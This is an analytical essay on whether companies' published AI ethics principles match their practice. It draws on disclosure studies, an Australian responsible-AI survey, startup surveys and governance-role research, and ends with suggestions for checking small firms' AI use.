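Partnership on AI's *Disclosure of AI-related impacts* (2025) found that 64% of the 50 companies it examined disclosed something about fairness or bias, but only 20% covered risks and opportunities from their suppliers' use of AI. A company that publishes nothing about its suppliers' use of AI may not check it, or may check it but think investors don't need to know.

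In the UNESCO data, companies that reported an impact assessment were nearly five times as likely as other companies to report a policy on human oversight. Of the 836 companies that reported an assessment, 28.7%, or about 240, also reported an oversight policy. About 369 companies reported such a policy in total, which leaves about 129 among the 2,136 companies that reported no assessment, or 6% of that group. This may be because careful companies do both, or because some companies publish more about everything they do.

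### What Australian firms believe and what they have done

A survey can reveal practices that firms don't publish. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), which the Australian government's National AI Centre sponsored, is based on an online survey of 418 people who make decisions about AI strategy. All worked at organisations with at least 20 staff that used AI or were introducing it. Many were at a fairly early stage, as 16% were still introducing AI and 42% used it in only part of the business.

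Respondents said whether they agreed with a statement about each of Australia's eight AI Ethics Principles. They also said which of 45 responsible AI practices their organisation had put in place. Between 76% and 84% agreed with each statement, but the most common practice was in place at 49% of organisations and the least common at 21%.

| Principle | Statement | Agreed | Related practice | In place |
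|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contestability | We have a timely process for people to challenge our AI's use or outcomes | 80% | Formal process for challenging AI-driven decisions | 36% |
| Accountability | Our leaders can be held accountable for our AI's impact | 81% | Clearly designated roles for responsible AI | 25% |
| Fairness | We have robust processes to minimise unfair treatment | 76% | Reviewed training data and algorithms for bias | 41% |
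| Transparency | We can show and explain how our algorithms work | 76% | Materials explaining AI inputs and decisions | 42% |

The contestability questions match most closely. 80% of respondents claimed a timely process and 36% reported a formal one, so at least 44% claimed a timely process without reporting a formal one. Some of these organisations may let customers complain by phone, which could be enough for a firm with 30 staff. Other respondents may have agreed with the statement because it was flattering.

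The size of the gap between confidence and practice depends on which questions Fifth Quadrant pairs. It reports a 35-point gap for human oversight, because 58% of respondents were highly confident about it but only 23% had special controls for self-learning or autonomous systems. However, 37% had a way for people to intervene in AI decisions, which is closer to what respondents were rating. With that figure, the gap is 21 points.

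The overall index score also mixes commitment with practice. Fifth Quadrant gives an organisation two points for each practice in place and one for each practice it plans, then converts the total to a score out of 100. An organisation that planned all 45 practices but had adopted none would score 50, above the average of 43 and high enough for the "Implementing" group.

The least common practice was assessing a vendor's claims about performance. Only 21% of the organisations had done this, though about two-thirds used systems from outside vendors. Even if all of that 21% bought from vendors, fewer than a third of buyers had assessed the claims (21 ÷ 67 ≈ 31%). Organisations with 20 to 99 staff had an average of 13 practices in place overall, not far below the average of 16 at those with 1,000 or more.

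Nearly 250 organisations have also assessed themselves with an online version of the index, according to Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net*. They averaged 44, and Fifth Quadrant concludes from the similar scores that 44 is a fair picture of the country. But the two groups had quite different practices in place:

| | Survey, 2025 | Online self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged leadership on responsible AI | 28% | 53% |
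| Had an AI risk or governance committee | 33% | 45% |
| Had recourse for members of the public harmed by AI | 30% | 21% |
| Average rating of own capability, out of 10 | 7.4 | 5.9 |

The last row may show that people are more candid when they want a useful report on their own firm than when they answer a survey. The wording also differed, since the survey question was about the ability to design and build responsible AI, and most firms that buy their tools never design or build AI.

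These surveys are less likely than company disclosures to miss a practice, because respondents can report unpublished practices that they know about.

### Whether AI startups paid a price for their principles

Turning down a customer is better evidence of commitment than publishing a principle, because it costs money. In *Ethical AI Development*, Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022) asked startups that build AI products whether they had taken such steps. They contacted 3,790 startups worldwide, mostly from the business database Crunchbase, and received 225 responses between January and March 2021, a response rate of 6%. The startups averaged 36 employees, but almost half had fewer than 11.

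The main analysis covers 160 startups, of which 93 (58%) had ethical AI principles. The survey asked about three costly results of having them:

| Step taken because of the principles | Startups | As a share of the 93 with principles |
|---|---|---|
| Turned down business | 37 | 40% |
| Stopped using certain training data | 33 | 35% |
| Dismissed an employee | 10 | 11% |

More than half of the startups with principles had taken at least one of these steps.

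This does not show that startups with principles took costly steps more often than startups without them. The question began "If your firm has ethical AI principles", so a founder who had refused a surveillance contract on grounds of conscience, but had no principles, couldn't report it. Bessen and colleagues give a correlation of 0.46 between having principles and turning down business, but the wording of the question is enough to produce it. There were 67 startups without principles and 123 that didn't report turning down business. If every "yes" came from a startup with principles, the correlation would have to be

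√((37/123) × (67/93)) ≈ 0.47

whatever the startups without principles had done.

The survey did ask every startup about some other steps, which allows a comparison between those with and without principles. Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022), in *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups*, report that startups with principles were more likely to offer training on unconscious bias, hire women and ethnic minorities as programmers, seek expert advice and look for more diverse training data. However, most of these steps cost less than refusing a sale, and a founder who cares about ethics may take them and also write principles without one leading to the other.

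Startups that worked with other technology firms to get data were 23 percentage points more likely to have AI ethics principles, and also 23 points more likely to have turned down business because of them. About 9 points of the second difference would arise because more of these startups had principles (0.23 × 0.40). Their partners' standards might explain some of the rest.

Bessen and colleagues suggest that large technology firms pass on their ethical norms to startups in this way, but their question covered technology firms of any size. *AI Startups and Ethics* (Impink, 2024) reports a larger survey with 376 responses, in which 59% of startups had principles. While 48% had a data-sharing relationship, only 15% had one with Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

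Startups with experience of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, were 18 percentage points more likely to have dropped training data because of their principles. This result is partly circular, because deleting data to comply with the GDPR was one way to count as experienced. A startup could have reported the same deletion in answer to both questions.

The low response rate is a serious weakness, since executives who are proud of their firm's ethics may have been more willing to answer. Bessen and colleagues adjust for differences in age and location between the startups that responded and those that didn't, but they can't adjust for interest in ethics. The executives also decided for themselves whether a step was due to the firm's principles, and nobody checked contracts or datasets. The survey covered any step a startup had "ever" taken, so older startups had had more opportunities to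 take each one.

The results are hard to apply to firms that buy AI. A typical early-stage firm has no training data to drop and no AI product it could refuse to sell. The survey also predates ChatGPT, which made AI available to firms with no technical staff.

### Who is responsible for the principles

Principles are easier to ignore if nobody is responsible for them. Frimpong and Botchey (2026), in *Where Are the AI Governance Roles?*, surveyed senior managers at 351 organisations about formal roles such as chief AI officer, AI ethics officer and algorithmic auditor. Many organisations that used AI had no such role. Existing roles often lacked authority, resources or a place in senior management.

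Frimpong and Botchey describe four levels of maturity: governance absence, symbolic governance, operational governance and institutionalised governance. The idea of symbolic governance comes from the sociologists Meyer and Rowan, who argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt formal structures to look legitimate to outsiders without changing how they work. An AI ethics officer who can't delay a product launch would be an example.

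The sample isn't representative. Frimpong and Botchey found organisations partly by searching websites and job adverts for phrases such as "AI ethics officer", and asked the people they contacted to forward the survey. This probably brought in too many organisations with formal roles, which makes it more notable that so many had none. But an organisation without a formal role may still have someone responsible for AI. In a firm of eight people, that person is usually the owner, who is responsible for everything else too.

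Kelley (2022), in *Employee Perceptions of the Effective Adoption of AI Principles*, asked employees what makes principles work in practice. The study is based on interviews with 49 people who worked directly with AI, from junior data scientists to a chief analytics officer, at 24 organisations in 11 countries. Kelley identified 11 factors that could affect whether an organisation adopts its principles effectively:

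- **People and management:** communication, management support, training, an ethics officer or office, organisational structure and an interdisciplinary approach
- **Checks and consequences:** a way to report problems, enforcement and measurement
- **Technology:** technical processes that accompany the principles, and adequate infrastructure

These are employees' perceptions, and Kelley didn't test whether organisations with more of these factors behave better. Some would be excessive for a small firm, but it costs the owner almost nothing to explain a rule, follow it and tell staff whom to ask.

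### Whether principles are mainly for show

Some critics think AI ethics principles do little except improve a company's reputation. Munn (2023), in *The Uselessness of AI Ethics*, argues that the principles are too contested or incoherent to apply, that the industry largely ignores ethics, and that companies face no consequences for breaking the principles.

The Australian survey gives this view some support, since many respondents claimed to follow principles but lacked the related practices. The data on company disclosures also fit it, but they would look much the same if companies had safeguards they didn't publish. In the startup survey, firms without principles were more likely to call data the most important resource in their market, so startups may be adopting principles mainly where they have little to lose by following them. The small experiment with the ACM code of ethics, which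 found no clear effect on developers' decisions, also fits the critics' view.

Defenders of principles reply that a firm has to decide what it wants before it can build safeguards, so a gap between principles and practice may be temporary. Principles can also give staff grounds to object. An employee told to paste tenants' medical details into a chatbot has a stronger case if the firm has promised in writing to protect privacy. Kelley's findings suggest that principles work better in this role if staff also have a way to report the problem and someone will act on the report.

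The startups that turned down business are the best evidence for this reply, even without a comparison group. Bessen and colleagues also cite Microsoft, Amazon and IBM as large firms that turned down business on principle, since they withheld facial recognition technology from police in 2020. But the three firms announced these decisions within days of one another, during mass protests over police violence, so public pressure may have mattered more than principle.

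So far there is only weak evidence that ethical practices are becoming more common, as they should if practice follows principles. Dotan and colleagues cite McKinsey's finding that the share of companies working to reduce bias and unfairness rose from 13% in 2019 to 17% in 2022, even though many new frameworks and tools appeared in between. The average score in the Australian index fell from 44 to 43 between 2024 and 2025. Firms new to AI could have held down the average while more experienced ones improved, and neither survey followed the same firms over time.

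Published principles seem to be poor evidence of safeguards, as critics argue. But they are not useless, since 37 startups said they had turned down business because of their principles.

### A small firm with no written principles

A firm with no AI policy can't fail to follow it, so policy–practice decoupling doesn't arise. Such a firm would look bad in a study of disclosures, but it may be more careful than a company with a published strategy. The way to find out is to look at the choices it makes about the AI it buys:

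| Choice | Closest measure in the studies above | Evidence to look for in a small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Assessing a vendor's claims | It tried the tool on its own past cases, or rejected a supplier |
| Data entered | Dropping training data | Staff remove names and medical details before using a chatbot |
| Permitted tasks | Turning down business | It stopped using AI for a task, or decided not to start |
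| Checks | Human-oversight policy | Drafts show corrections, and staff can describe a mistake they caught |

Some of these steps are weak evidence of ethical commitment because they are easy. Removing a tenant's name from a prompt takes seconds and protects the firm as well as the tenant. The evidence would be much stronger if a firm gave up a tool that saves ten hours a week because the tool seemed to rank older applicants unfairly, or if a startup turned down a customer for ethical reasons.

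Researchers could avoid the flaw in the startup survey by asking every firm the same question, such as "Have you ever stopped using AI for something, or decided against it, because you thought it was wrong?" They could ask about written principles separately, then compare firms that have them with firms that don't. Asking an employee as well as the owner would help.

Means–ends decoupling can still occur in a small firm, because a person may check every AI draft and miss most of the mistakes. If the checker has agreed to occasional tests, the owner can put a wrong refund period into five of the next 20 drafts and stop any the checker misses before they reach a customer. If the checker catches only two of the five, the firm needs a better check, such as comparing each draft with a list of the current refund terms.
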